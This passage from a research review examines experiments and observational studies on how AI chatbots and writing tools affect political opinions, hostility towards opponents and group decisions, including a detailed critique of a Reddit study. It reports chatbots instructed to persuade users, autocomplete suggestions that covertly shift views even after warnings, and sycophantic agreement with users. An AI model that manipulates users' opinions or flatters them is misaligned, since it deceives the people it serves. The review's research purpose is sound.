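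The chatbot's manner mattered much more for people's feelings towards opponents. The listening chatbot raised people's warmth towards someone who disagreed with them by 0.23 SD compared with the control group and by 0.55 SD compared with the blunt chatbot. These figures imply that people felt colder towards opponents after talking to the blunt chatbot than after the control chat about firefighters. Hruschka and Appel accept that chatbots of this kind could fuel polarisation.

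The blunt chatbot therefore moderated people's opinions while apparently making them more hostile. This suggests that making a chatbot disagree more often wouldn't be enough to reduce group bias. The chatbot that acknowledged people's views but didn't ask questions produced warmer feelings than the blunt one, but not significantly warmer than the control. Hruschka and Appel measured all of this immediately after the conversation, so the effects may have faded as quickly as those of the simulated opponents.

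### Steering people towards the middle

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, gave a chatbot a more specific goal. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated their support for aid to Ukraine from 1 (stop it) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win), and then had up to six minutes to talk to GPT-4o. Walter gave one version of the chatbot a list of fact-checked arguments and told it to persuade everyone to choose 4, "keep the current level of support". He excluded people who had chosen 4 at the start, so every participant had room to become more moderate.

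Among users of the persuasive chatbot, 33% moved closer to the midpoint, compared with 9% of the control group. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58. About a month later, 70% of participants answered the question again in what looked like an unrelated survey, and a significant effect remained. People also said they better understood those who disagreed with them, but they felt no warmer towards them and were no more likely to think they shared the same moral values.

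The control chatbot had instructions to confirm participants' existing views, make them feel validated and avoid raising any doubts, although Walter describes it as neutral. The experiment is therefore also a small test of flattery. Of those who used this chatbot, 6.7% moved further from the midpoint, 9.1% moved closer, and the rest stayed at the same distance. The gap between liberals and conservatives barely changed, from 1.80 to 1.84.

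This seems to conflict with the gun control experiment, in which an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme by 2.68 percentage points. But that is only about 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 7. A change that small could easily be missed when most people choose the same whole number twice, and people who start at 1 or 7 can't become more extreme. Walter also had no group without a political chat, so the results can't isolate the effect of validation.

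In a second experiment, Walter tested whether a chatbot was needed. More than 800 people either discussed immigration with the persuasive chatbot, discussed it with a human who would earn a dollar for moving them towards the middle, or read the arguments as plain text. Opinions moved towards the midpoint in all three groups, though the change was not significant in the group that talked to humans. No method was significantly better than another. People enjoyed the chatbot most, but reading a list of arguments moved opinions at least as much.

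The chatbot slightly increased people's belief that opponents shared their moral values, by 2.9 points out of 100. But it made no significant difference to how much of a dollar participants gave to someone who disagreed with them, which averaged 20 to 25 cents in every group. This giving task is one of the few measures in this research that resembles Tajfel's, in which people divided money between members of different groups.

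The middle of a scale isn't necessarily neutral either. On Ukraine, the midpoint was existing US government policy. A chatbot that persuaded everyone to accept that policy would reduce ideological polarisation, but so would one that persuaded everyone to end all aid. If its instructions set a different target, Walter's chatbot could push people away from the middle instead, although he didn't test how well that would work.

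### Arguing one's own side or the other

Debate teachers often ask students to argue for a view they reject, so that they come up with the other side's reasons themselves. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested this exercise with 527 Americans. Some argued for their own position, and others argued against it. Most of them did so with a chatbot that took the opposite side, but 58 wrote an essay alone. They repeated the exercise two weeks later on a new topic.

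People who defended their own position against the chatbot benefited more than those who argued against their own position, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The gap between their opinions of people who agreed and disagreed with them shrank by 0.21 SD more, and their views on the issue moved 0.20 SD further towards the other side.

The chatbot's arguments may explain this result. A supporter of gun control who defended it, for example, would hear the chatbot argue against it. A supporter who had to attack it would instead hear the chatbot defend their real opinion, which could cancel some of the benefit of thinking up opposing reasons.

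A collaborative tone helped people who argued against their own view, but it made no significant difference to those who defended their own view. Averaged over all conditions, the chatbot conversations were no better than essays at improving feelings towards the other side, though the small essay group makes this comparison imprecise. People who argued against their own view with a chatbot reported taking the other side's perspective 0.53 SD less than those who did so in an essay.

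### Why the results differ

The experiments that aimed to reduce hostility used different comparisons, which explains some of the differences between their results.

| Experiment | Compared with | Length | Feelings towards the other side | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, agreeing opponent | Agreeing ally | Up to four exchanges | Affective polarisation 5.3 points lower | No significant difference after a month |
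| Lira Luttges and colleagues, Democrats | Chat about cats and dogs | Five minutes | 9.8 points warmer | 1.0 point after a week, not significant |
| Hruschka and Appel, listening chatbot | Chat about firefighters | At least six messages | 0.23 SD warmer | Not measured |
| Walter, Ukraine | Chatbot that confirmed views | Up to six minutes | No significant change | Opinions still more moderate after a month |
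| Zhu and colleagues, defending one's own view | Arguing against one's own view | Two sessions, two weeks apart | Gap fell by 0.21 SD more | – |

If a chatbot ally that agrees with the user increases hostility, comparing other chatbots with it makes them look better. Comparing them with a chat about pets avoids this, but it combines the effect of the chatbot's answers with the effect of thinking about the other party for five minutes. It also makes the study's purpose easier to guess. Someone who has just interviewed a friendly simulated Republican and is then asked how they feel about Republicans can probably tell what the researchers are testing. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by giving everyone a political conversation with a partisan chatbot.

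The experiments also differed in what the chatbot talked about. The simulated opponents told people what members of the other party think, and feelings about that party improved. Walter's chatbot gave reasons for and against sending aid to Ukraine, and people's opinions about aid changed but their feelings hardly did. A person can come to think the current level of aid is sensible without learning anything about people who want to end the aid.

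Opinion changes in Walter's experiment also lasted longer than changes in warmth did in the other experiments. This might be because people remember a useful argument about aid for weeks, while they keep seeing new reasons in the news and on social media to dislike the other party. But none of these experiments compared the two kinds of change over time with the same chatbot and the same people.

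### From steered chatbots to ordinary ones

A developer or a campaign could use a chatbot to steer users in either direction. There is strong evidence that chatbots can move users towards whichever candidate or policy their instructions favour. The evidence on hostility is more mixed. Several chatbots with suitable instructions reduced it for a short time, but the results for the blunt chatbot and the agreeing ally suggest that others could increase it. No experiment in this section was designed to make people hate the other party, presumably for ethical reasons, so the possible size of the harm is unknown.

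We can't infer the effects of ordinary chatbots from these results, because the researchers chose the chatbot's goal, topic and users. When Velez and colleagues let users choose the topic, the subject on which the chatbot was secretly trying to persuade them rarely came up. Outside an experiment, people would also have to seek out the conversations that reduce hostility, and participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment liked those less than the conversation with an ally who agreed with them.

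The largest difference between these experiments and everyday use is that ordinary chatbots don't introduce themselves as Democrats or Republicans, although some companies do sell partisan ones. Kim and colleagues found that a chatbot's agreement raised or lowered affective polarisation depending on its party, but we can't tell from their results what happens when it has none. Users may assume a party anyway. A conservative who thinks of ChatGPT as left-wing might react to its agreement as if an opponent had agreed, and come to like the other side a little more. A liberal with the same impression might take the agreement as support from an ally. Researchers could test this by asking people which party they associate with an unlabelled chatbot, randomly varying how much it agrees with them, and comparing their feelings towards both parties with those of a control group that doesn't chat.

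## Experiments with AI help in group discussion and writing

Most of the experiments so far measured one person's opinions or feelings after a conversation with a chatbot. But people also use AI to write to each other, and this can change a group even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose six Greens and six Oranges, from the invented parties in earlier sections, discuss tax in three mixed chat rooms. An AI writing tool makes their messages blunter, so people move to rooms where they feel more welcome. An hour later, all the Greens are in one room and all the Oranges in another. A survey about tax would show no change, but everyone now hears mainly from their own side, and group polarisation could follow.

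### Message suggestions and the choice of group

Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *From Social Division to Cohesion with AI Message Suggestions*, tested whether AI suggestions affect whom people choose to talk to. In July and August 2025, 557 people in the US took part in 60 online sessions of 6 to 15 people. Each session went as follows:

1. Participants rated their agreement with seven political statements, on subjects such as gun control and immigration, from −3 to +3. The researchers picked the subject on which the session's views varied most.
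2. Groups of two to four people discussed it by text for three minutes. Nobody could see anyone else's rating.
3. Everyone had a minute to stay, join another group or start a new one. They could see who was in each group and read what its members had written.
4. They repeated the discussion and the choice until they had finished four rounds.

In a third of the sessions, participants wrote everything themselves. In the others, GPT-4o suggested messages that they could send with one click, edit or ignore. Half of these assisted sessions had individual help, which built on the user's own stance. Its instructions were to reinforce that stance "even if it is divisive" and not to seek compromise. The other half had relational help, which also took account of the rest of the group's views. Its instructions were to support the user's view while acknowledging other people's points, finding common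 ground or using a cooperative tone.

The main outcome was stance assortativity, which measures how far people share a group with others who think like them. It is a correlation between the ratings of people in the same group and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose three people rate a statement +2, three rate it −2, and they form two groups of three. Assortativity is 1 if each group contains only people who agree, and −0.33 if each has two people from one side and one from the other. Random splits of these six people would average −0.2, so in small groups the change over time is more informative than the level.

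The table shows how much each measure changed per round without AI, and how much more or less it changed with each kind of help.

| Measure | No AI help | Individual help, compared with none | Relational help, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance assortativity | +0.017 (p = 0.230) | −0.010 (p = 0.608) | −0.056 (p = 0.004) |
| Distance between the groups' average ratings | +0.108 (p = 0.017) | +0.184 (p = 0.004) | −0.060 (p = 0.350) |
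| Distance between members of the same group | −0.029 (p = 0.266) | −0.047 (p = 0.206) | +0.068 (p = 0.070) |
| Conversation partners per person | +0.358 (p < 0.001) | +0.185 (p = 0.028) | −0.031 (p = 0.712) |

With relational help, assortativity fell by an average of 0.135 over the four rounds, so people ended up in groups with more mixed views. Individual help made no significant difference to assortativity, and the estimate was slightly in the direction of less clustering. Huq and colleagues nevertheless wrote in the abstract of their first version that individual help "leads users to segregate into like-minded groups". Individual help did widen the distance between groups' average positions, but it didn't make people more likely to share a group with those who agreed with them.

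Both can be true if most people gather in one large group while a few leave it. For example, if four people at +2 and four at −2 form one group and two people at +3 form another, the groups' averages are 0 and +3, a wide gap. But 28 of the 29 pairs of conversation partners are in the mixed group, so assortativity is close to zero, at about −0.06. Huq and colleagues found signs of this pattern, especially with individual AI help.

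### Tone, volume and hidden disagreement

AI wrote 45.1% of the messages in the sessions with individual help and 37.0% in those with relational help, and people sent nearly all of these unedited. People with AI help wrote about a quarter fewer messages themselves than people without it, but the total number of messages was still 37.9% higher with individual help and 20.0% higher with relational help. The people who used the suggestions most also sent the most messages, so the AI's style had a disproportionate influence on the discussion.

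Relational help mainly changed the tone of messages. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the average message scored 0.249 with relational help and 0.113 without AI. Even the messages people wrote themselves became more positive. About a third of participants left their group after each round, whatever kind of help they had, so the suggestions affected which groups people formed but not how often they moved.

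In Huq and colleagues' statistical model, groups tended to be more clustered by opinion in the round after people sent more messages, but less so if the messages were also positive. The changes in tone and volume are a plausible explanation for the clustering, but the researchers randomised the kind of help, not tone and volume separately, so something else about the suggestions could be responsible.

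Relational help may have made disagreement harder to see. One user opposed stricter immigration rules in a group that mostly disagreed. The AI suggested saying that children's safety was key but that supporting migrants could enrich the community too. A reader could take that for a mild version of either view. Participants couldn't see each other's ratings, so some may have stayed in mixed groups because they didn't realise how mixed the groups were. Huq and colleagues acknowledge that a positive style might mask real disagreement.

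The experiment is evidence about who talks to whom, but not about affective polarisation, because it didn't measure feelings towards parties or their supporters. It is also weak evidence about whether opinions changed, because updating a rating was optional. Participants changed their ratings in only 6.4% of cases, but someone whose view had shifted slightly might not have bothered.

### AI tools in online comment threads

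AI already writes some replies on sites such as Reddit, and platforms could build similar tools into their comment boxes. In *The impact of generative AI on social media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 680 Americans into groups of five to test four such tools. Each group discussed three topics for ten minutes each: whether cats are smarter than dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. Each of the others had either a chatbot beside the discussion, ideas for starting a conversation, feedback on draft comments, or three ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral.

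All four tools made comments longer. With the chatbot, the average rose from about 19 words to 29. But readers gave more "dislikes" in every AI condition, and people in the groups with the chatbot or the conversation ideas rated other participants' comments as less informative and lower in quality than people without AI did. AI that summarises a discussion may work differently from AI that helps to write it. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments on simulated social media in which summaries raised the quality of users' comments without systematically making them more toxic.

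In Møller and colleagues' study, 48.6% of the 1,197 ready-made replies that people chose agreed with the comment they were answering, and 21.4% disagreed. The share that agreed was higher in discussions about basic income (51.3%) than in those about cats and dogs (43.3%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). Choosing to agree doesn't necessarily mean favoring one's own side, because the groups were formed randomly and any member could have written the original comment.

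Participants who had the feedback tool felt they shared values with 42.5% of the other people in their group, compared with 33.9% for those without it. They may have become slightly more inclined to see strangers as allies, or the comments may just have been easier to relate to. Møller and colleagues didn't ask for people's views on basic income or their feelings about political parties before and after the discussions, so their experiment can't show whether the tools divided people or moved everyone in the same direction.

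### Auto-complete and a shift in one direction

In a study published in Science Advances in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues measured the opinions of 2,582 people who wrote short essays on public issues, some with an AI that suggested how to continue each sentence. The study followed *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. In that experiment, an assistant that favoured one answer changed both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

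Dolan (2026) describes the newer experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions in favour of testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments don't seem to explain the whole shift.

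In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not. Warning participants about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference.

This is further evidence on whether users discount a slant they know about, as Conlon and Schwardmann's formal model assumes. People who were warned that the suggestions were biased had a reason to discount them, but their views shifted as much as those of people who weren't warned. They may have found it hard to judge how much to correct for the bias. About three-quarters of the participants who had the AI's help also called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete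 may subtly shape views on social issues*.

It isn't clear why writing with the AI changes opinions. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, or infer from the essay what they must believe. Or the suggestions may leave one side's arguments fresh in their minds. This last explanation fits the finding that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words in the first experiment. But those people chose to reject the suggestions, so they may have differed from the rest to begin with.

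AI suggestions can also influence which topics people write about. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analysed 1,290 sessions in which people wrote about social media with an assistant that was either positive or critical about it. The positive assistant suggested more ideas about global connections and access to news, while the critical one suggested more about addiction and bullying. People's essays shifted towards the topics their assistant suggested more often.

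The AI pushed everyone who wrote about a topic with its help in the same direction, so these experiments show a common shift rather than growing division. The influence was consistent across political leanings, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

Personalised suggestions could instead push users apart. If an auto-complete tool gave each user arguments for their own side, and this shifted each side's opinions by nearly half a point, the two sides would end up nearly a full point further apart. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because people who already hold a strong view have less room to move. The individual help that Huq and colleagues tested was this kind of tool, but they didn't systematically measure opinions again after the discussions.

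### Groupthink in teams

A group can also think badly because its members agree too readily, which the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink. He studied disastrous American foreign-policy decisions and argued that the desire for consensus had kept capable officials from properly weighing the alternatives. *Cognitive biases as interrupters in evidence based practice decision-making* lists among the signs members censoring themselves, silencing dissenters, believing that everyone agrees and stereotyping outsiders. Only the last directly concerns an out-group. Groupthink also differs from group polarisation, since a team can become unanimous without anyone becoming more extreme.

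In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help teams avoid such mistakes. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member had some facts that the others didn't, and these pointed each member to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by sharing what its members knew. A third of the groups had no AI. In the rest, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a consensus seemed to be forming too early. It sent these messages either to each person privately or to the whole group, and it wasn't told which candidate was best.

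All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without AI and in 56.5% of groups with either version of it. But groups with AI were also unanimous more often, and one can calculate how often groups agreed on a wrong candidate from the odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report.

| Condition (46 groups each) | Unanimous | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
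| No AI | 23 | 15 | 8 |
| AI messages to each person | 37 | 26 | 11 |
| AI messages to the whole group | 38 | 26 | 12 |

Unanimous groups were right about two-thirds of the time in all three conditions, so the AI seems to have improved results mainly by leaving fewer groups split, rather than by making unanimous decisions more accurate. The small increase in wrong unanimous decisions could easily be chance. The rise in agreement does not necessarily mean that people were giving in to pressure. When the AI's messages were sent to the whole group, members shared more of the private facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average, compared with 1.7 without AI). Everyone also had a financial reason to agree, because the bonus required a unanimous vote for the right person.

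Those groups consisted of equals, but Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put one member under pressure in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They divided 96 Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. The background information steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one. Every group made one decision without AI and another with one of two tools. One tool raised its own counterarguments at regular intervals. The other did this too, but also let the junior privately send it objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

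The final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The tool that only raised its own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and somewhat improved juniors' satisfaction. The private channel got juniors to participate more, but they felt less safe expressing disagreement and were less satisfied. Lee and colleagues warn that passing on someone's dissent through an AI may marginalise that person further, because it hides that a human disagrees. Only 12 juniors used each tool, so these differences need testing with many more people.

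The tools in both team experiments had instructions to question an emerging consensus, whereas an ordinary chatbot tends to agree with its user. Team members who each consult such a chatbot before a meeting may arrive more confident in their own views and less open to changing them. In the experiment by Song et al., with 83 participants, people whose chatbot had opposed them were more likely to change their opinion in the later discussion with another person than people whose chatbot had agreed with them or stayed balanced.

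## Observations of real use: Reddit, surveys and reported cases

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves whether and how to use AI, so researchers have to estimate what the same people would have written or believed without a chatbot. One team tried to do this with millions of Reddit comments. Pollsters have asked users directly, and journalists have reported individual cases.

### A political forum before and after ChatGPT

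*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) examines r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The data consist of 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 people. They cover September 2022 to February 2023 (the ChatGPT year) and the same months one year earlier (the comparison year).

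The researchers scored each comment's slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on phrases that one party used more than the other in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" and "voting rights act" count as liberal, while "illegal immigrants" and "gas prices" count as conservative. They then averaged each commenter's scores from June to the start of December 2021. Commenters with an average below 0 were grouped as liberal-leaning, and those above 0 as conservative-leaning. The remaining 59.4% of commenters were neutral, but they wrote only 17.9% of the comments.

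Political talk may change every winter, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in the ChatGPT year − change in the comparison year

If the share of comments about tax rose by 5 percentage points after November 2022 and by 3 points after November 2021, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be the extra 2 points. This estimate is right only if the share would also have risen by 3 points after November 2022 without ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues also compared each author with themselves over time, so that a change in who was posting wouldn't be mistaken for a change in what people wrote.

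Wang and colleagues report that comments by liberal-leaning users became 0.0030 more liberal and comments by conservative-leaning users became 0.0026 more conservative, relative to the year before. Replies that looked AI-written moved towards the side of the person they answered, which strengthened agreement among allies and softened disagreement between opponents. Hostile and toxic language also fell. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT made the forum more divided but more polite, and they attribute the division to sycophancy.

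They are careful to say that this concerns what people posted. A liberal who posts more liberal comments has not necessarily become more liberal.

### Which year changed

The estimated effect for liberal-leaning authors comes almost entirely from the comparison year, when their comments became 0.0029 more conservative after November 2021. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, their comments became 0.0001 more liberal, which is practically no change. Subtracting the first change from the second gives the reported −0.0030. Conservative-leaning authors did not become more conservative after ChatGPT's release. Their comments became 0.0003 more liberal, compared with 0.0029 more liberal in the comparison year.

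The way the researchers sorted the authors could explain this. They used comments from June to the start of December 2021, a period that includes the whole first half of the comparison year. For example, someone with no particular leaning might write "gun violence" twice in October 2021, after a shooting. Those comments put the author in the liberal-leaning group and also lower the author's average for that autumn. In the winter the author writes about other things and the average returns to about 0, which looks like a move to the right. Likewise, an author who happened to write about "gas prices" would seem to move left.

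Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens whenever researchers select people for a high or low score that is partly due to luck. By the autumn of 2022, the lucky or unlucky phrases were long past, so the scores had already drifted back.

Wang and colleagues' robustness checks support this explanation. They repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out six months or a year earlier. If each check also used the same months of the previous year for comparison, their published coefficients give the change in slant at five dates. Negative numbers mean comments became more liberal.

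| Date | Period used to sort authors | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 2020 | Not yet begun | −0.0003 | −0.0001 |
| End of May 2021 | Begins | −0.0033 | +0.0018 |
| End of November 2021 | Ends | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| End of May 2022 | Over | +0.0003 | −0.0002 |
| End of November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | Over | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |

The two groups moved apart when the sorting period began and back together when it ended. At the other three dates, including ChatGPT's release, they hardly moved. An ordinary winter effect can't explain the shift in November 2021, because nothing similar happened in November 2020. Using 2020 as the comparison year instead shrinks the estimated effect of ChatGPT to about 0.0002, in the direction of less polarisation. But 2020 is also an imperfect comparison, because it included a presidential election.

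A check that uses a pretend release should find almost no effect, because the release didn't happen. In these checks, however, the groups appeared to move together by amounts close to the main result. Wang and colleagues treat the checks as reassuring because the groups did not move apart.

They also point out that the gap opened immediately after the release date, with little sign of a trend before it. That timing doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The sorting period ended on 1 December 2021, within a day of the cutoff in the comparison year, so regression to the mean would appear at the same time.

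The August 2026 version of the paper acknowledges in its limitations section that the pattern is a "relative deviation from the baseline trend", not an absolute divergence. But it keeps the overlapping sorting period, and its abstract still reports that ChatGPT intensified polarisation. The explanation given here is inferred from the published coefficients, and confirming it would require reanalysing the comments. The simplest way would be to sort authors only by what they wrote before September 2021, so that both halves of both years came after the sorting period.

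### Who seemed to change most

The estimated effect was about four times as large among less active commenters (the bottom 90% by number of comments) as among the most active 10%. Wang and colleagues think this is because the less active commenters relied more on ChatGPT, but regression to the mean predicts the same difference. An average of three comments depends much more on chance than an average of three hundred, so occasional commenters' averages should move further toward the overall mean.

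It also predicts the largest drift among authors with the most extreme scores, and the paper reports this pattern. For the most extreme third of liberal-leaning authors, the estimated effect was −0.0146. Their comments became 0.0150 more conservative in the comparison year and 0.0004 more conservative in the ChatGPT year.

The evidence that less active authors used ChatGPT has a similar weakness. It rests on an apparent increase of about three words in the length of their comments, since AI text tends to be longer. But the comments of less active liberal-leaning authors became 0.2 words shorter in the ChatGPT year. They only appear to have grown because they shrank by 3.2 words in the comparison year. That drop could also be a result of the sorting, because a long comment is more likely to contain one of the scored phrases and so to get its author into the liberal or conservative group.

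### Scoring slant and detecting AI text

The slant scores would be hard to interpret even without the timing problem. At least half of all comments score exactly 0. The shift of 0.003 is less than a tenth of the scores' standard deviation (0.035), but Wang and colleagues call it substantial because it would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Both descriptions are accurate, because so many comments score near 0 that a tiny shift moves a comment past many others.

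The researchers compared their phrase-count scores with those of seven AI classifiers that also judge political slant. All seven agreed with these scores more often than expected by chance, but the closest explained only 0.1% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.03. One phrase, "federal income tax", appears on the published lists of typical phrases for both parties.

The scores also attributed more comments to conservative-leaning authors (3.47 million) than to liberal-leaning ones (2.18 million), which is surprising because r/politics has a reputation for leaning left. A likely reason is that the method detects topics better than opinions. It counts "money laundering" and "voter id laws" as Republican phrases, so a Democrat who accuses Donald Trump of money laundering or attacks voter ID laws would score as a conservative. Many of the authors labeled conservative-leaning may therefore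 be liberals writing about subjects that Republicans raised in Congress.

Identifying AI-written comments is even harder. The researchers used a detector that OpenAI had released by 2019, three years before ChatGPT. It gave the average comment a 28.6% probability of being human, even though nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT's release. The researchers counted the 30% of comments with the lowest probabilities as AI-assisted. They accept that the detector misclassifies some comments but argue that random errors average out over millions of them. However, errors that depend on a comment's length or style don't average out.

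The true share of AI-assisted comments in those first three months was probably much lower than 30%. Only 18% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT by July 2023, according to the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). If 2% of comments on the forum had AI help, each of them would have to be 0.15 more extreme than without that help to move the average by 0.003, which is more than four standard deviations.

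This also affects the finding that AI-assisted replies echo the post they answer. The finding is plausible, since Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT tends to adopt its users' political vocabulary. But comments the detector labels AI-assisted are longer on average, and a long reply to a post about gun violence is more likely to repeat the phrase "gun violence" than a short one, whoever wrote it. Wang and colleagues report the echoing for replies posted after ChatGPT's release. A good test would apply the same detector to replies from 2021, before ChatGPT was available. If the replies it labeled AI-assisted echoed their posts just as much, sycophancy could not be the cause.

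### Less hostile comments

The fall in hostility is better supported, because it happened in the ChatGPT year. The researchers measured hostility by how close a comment's words are in meaning to the word "hate". The score fell by 0.0041 among liberal-leaning authors and 0.0045 among conservative-leaning ones after November 2022, compared with 0.0002 for each group after November 2021. The later declines are small, roughly 0.03 SD. Toxicity, which a separate program scored, fell by less than 0.01 SD, and in the main analysis that fall was significant only at a lenient level (p < 0.10).

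It is less clear whether ChatGPT caused the decline. The United States held midterm elections on 8 November 2022 and had no national elections in the autumn of 2021. People may argue more angrily during a campaign and calm down afterwards, which would lower hostility only in the ChatGPT year. Wang and colleagues tested whether the election explained the change in slant, but don't report the same test for hostility.

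Hostility also fell in comments that the detector labelled as human-written, and it fell more among the most active commenters, who showed little sign of using AI. The researchers suggest that polite AI-written comments made everyone else more polite. But an end to campaigning would produce the same pattern without any AI.

A forum can become more civil without becoming less affectively polarised, although the paper uses that term. Hostility fell by 0.0058 when conservative-leaning authors replied to each other and by 0.0055 when they replied to liberal-leaning authors. If people become slightly kinder to everyone, the gap in warmth between their own side and the other does not change.

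### How many people ask chatbots about politics

The Reddit study covers the first months of generative AI chatbots, which about half of American adults now use. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% used ChatGPT, far more than any other chatbot. Only 8% used Grok and 6% used Claude, which Törnberg and colleagues found to attract supporters of different parties, so any sorting of Americans into partisan chatbots was still limited.

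Estimates of AI use for elections vary much more. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites two surveys, one by the Pew Research Center that puts the figure at 8% of American adults and one by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center that puts it at 40%.

Survey estimates of how many people get news from chatbots depend heavily on how the question is asked. When Gottfried and colleagues asked whether people ever used chatbots to get news, 13% of adults said yes. Six months earlier, Pew Research Center had asked 5,153 adults how often they did so, and reported in *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* that 2% said often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely. That is a total of 25%, nearly twice the later figure, even though chatbots had become more popular in the meantime. People who have asked a chatbot about the news once or twice may answer "no"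 to a yes-or-no question but "rarely" when that option is available.

Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots, with young voters and voters of colour the most likely to do so. Many more people see AI text without asking for it. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results.

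What people ask AI matters as much for group bias as how many people ask. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat who asked Claude for help with the Los Angeles mayoral race. She requested links to well-regarded progressive groups and strategic voting options because she hoped to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude linked to voter guides and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over city council member Nithya Raman.

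Taylor chose her side before she asked the chatbot, which then helped her act on it. An audit that uses prepared, neutral questions, as the Algorithms+Elections Project's did, would miss this kind of use. A well-informed friend might have given Taylor the same advice, so the case is weak evidence of sycophancy, but it shows how a chatbot can supply one side's sources without hiding anything or flattering the user.

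Surveys have asked little about how chatbots affect feelings towards other people. Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users how chatbots affected their relationships. About 13% said chatbots helped their relationships, 15% said chatbots hurt them, and 72% saw no effect. This fits the small changes that Ibrahim and colleagues measured over three weeks, but people may not notice gradual changes, and the question didn't mention politics or groups.

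### Feeling more certain after using AI

One survey result appears to show directly that chatbots harden people's views. The Collective Intelligence Project surveys people around the world about AI. In its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 44.5% of people said they felt more certain about their beliefs after interacting with AI, and 4.8% said they felt less certain. The organisation concludes that AI reinforces beliefs more powerfully than social media does. It calculates that AI is a third as likely as social media to cause doubt, which implies that about 14% of people felt less certain after using social media.

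*Designed to Agree*, an article in the Tech and Social Cohesion newsletter, takes this further, claiming that people become more certain the more they talk to AI. The reported percentages don't establish that, because they describe how people say they felt after using AI, without comparing heavy users with light ones or following the same people over time.

Greater certainty can also be justified. Someone who believes that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol should become more certain when a chatbot correctly confirms it. The figure covers beliefs in general, so it mixes cases like this with political opinions. The comparison with social media is also hard to interpret, because people usually go to a chatbot to settle a question, whereas on social media they run into strangers who contradict them. More doubt after social media could reflect better arguments or just a larger number of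 them.

Experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann measured certainty directly and found no rise in it with ordinary chatbots. People may remember the conversations that settled something and forget the rest.

The sample is also unusual. The organisation's *How the World Lives with AI* describes surveying "a representative sample of the globe" every other month through an AI-enabled interface. In a comment on one round, the Collective Intelligence Project reported a sample of 1,000 people from around 70 countries. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports 1,052 people in 68 countries for the fourth round, while *Designed to Agree* reports over 2,000 in 70 countries for the results on certainty. Even the largest of these samples averages only about 30 people per country.

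These respondents seem to use AI far more than the public does, at least in the United States. In the index, 67% used AI for emotional support at least once a month. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 10% of American adults, and 20% of those who use chatbots, ever turned to them for emotional support or advice. Differences between countries and between questions could explain some of this gap. But if the survey mainly reached enthusiasts, the 44.5% figure comes from people who already trust AI and are likely to accept what it tells them.

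According to Tech and Social Cohesion, 77% of respondents wished AI were better at offering alternative viewpoints and correcting information. In experiments, though, people who could try several chatbots have tended to choose the agreeable one. People can want to hear the other side in principle and still find it unpleasant to talk with a chatbot that disagrees with them.

### Reported cases of extremism

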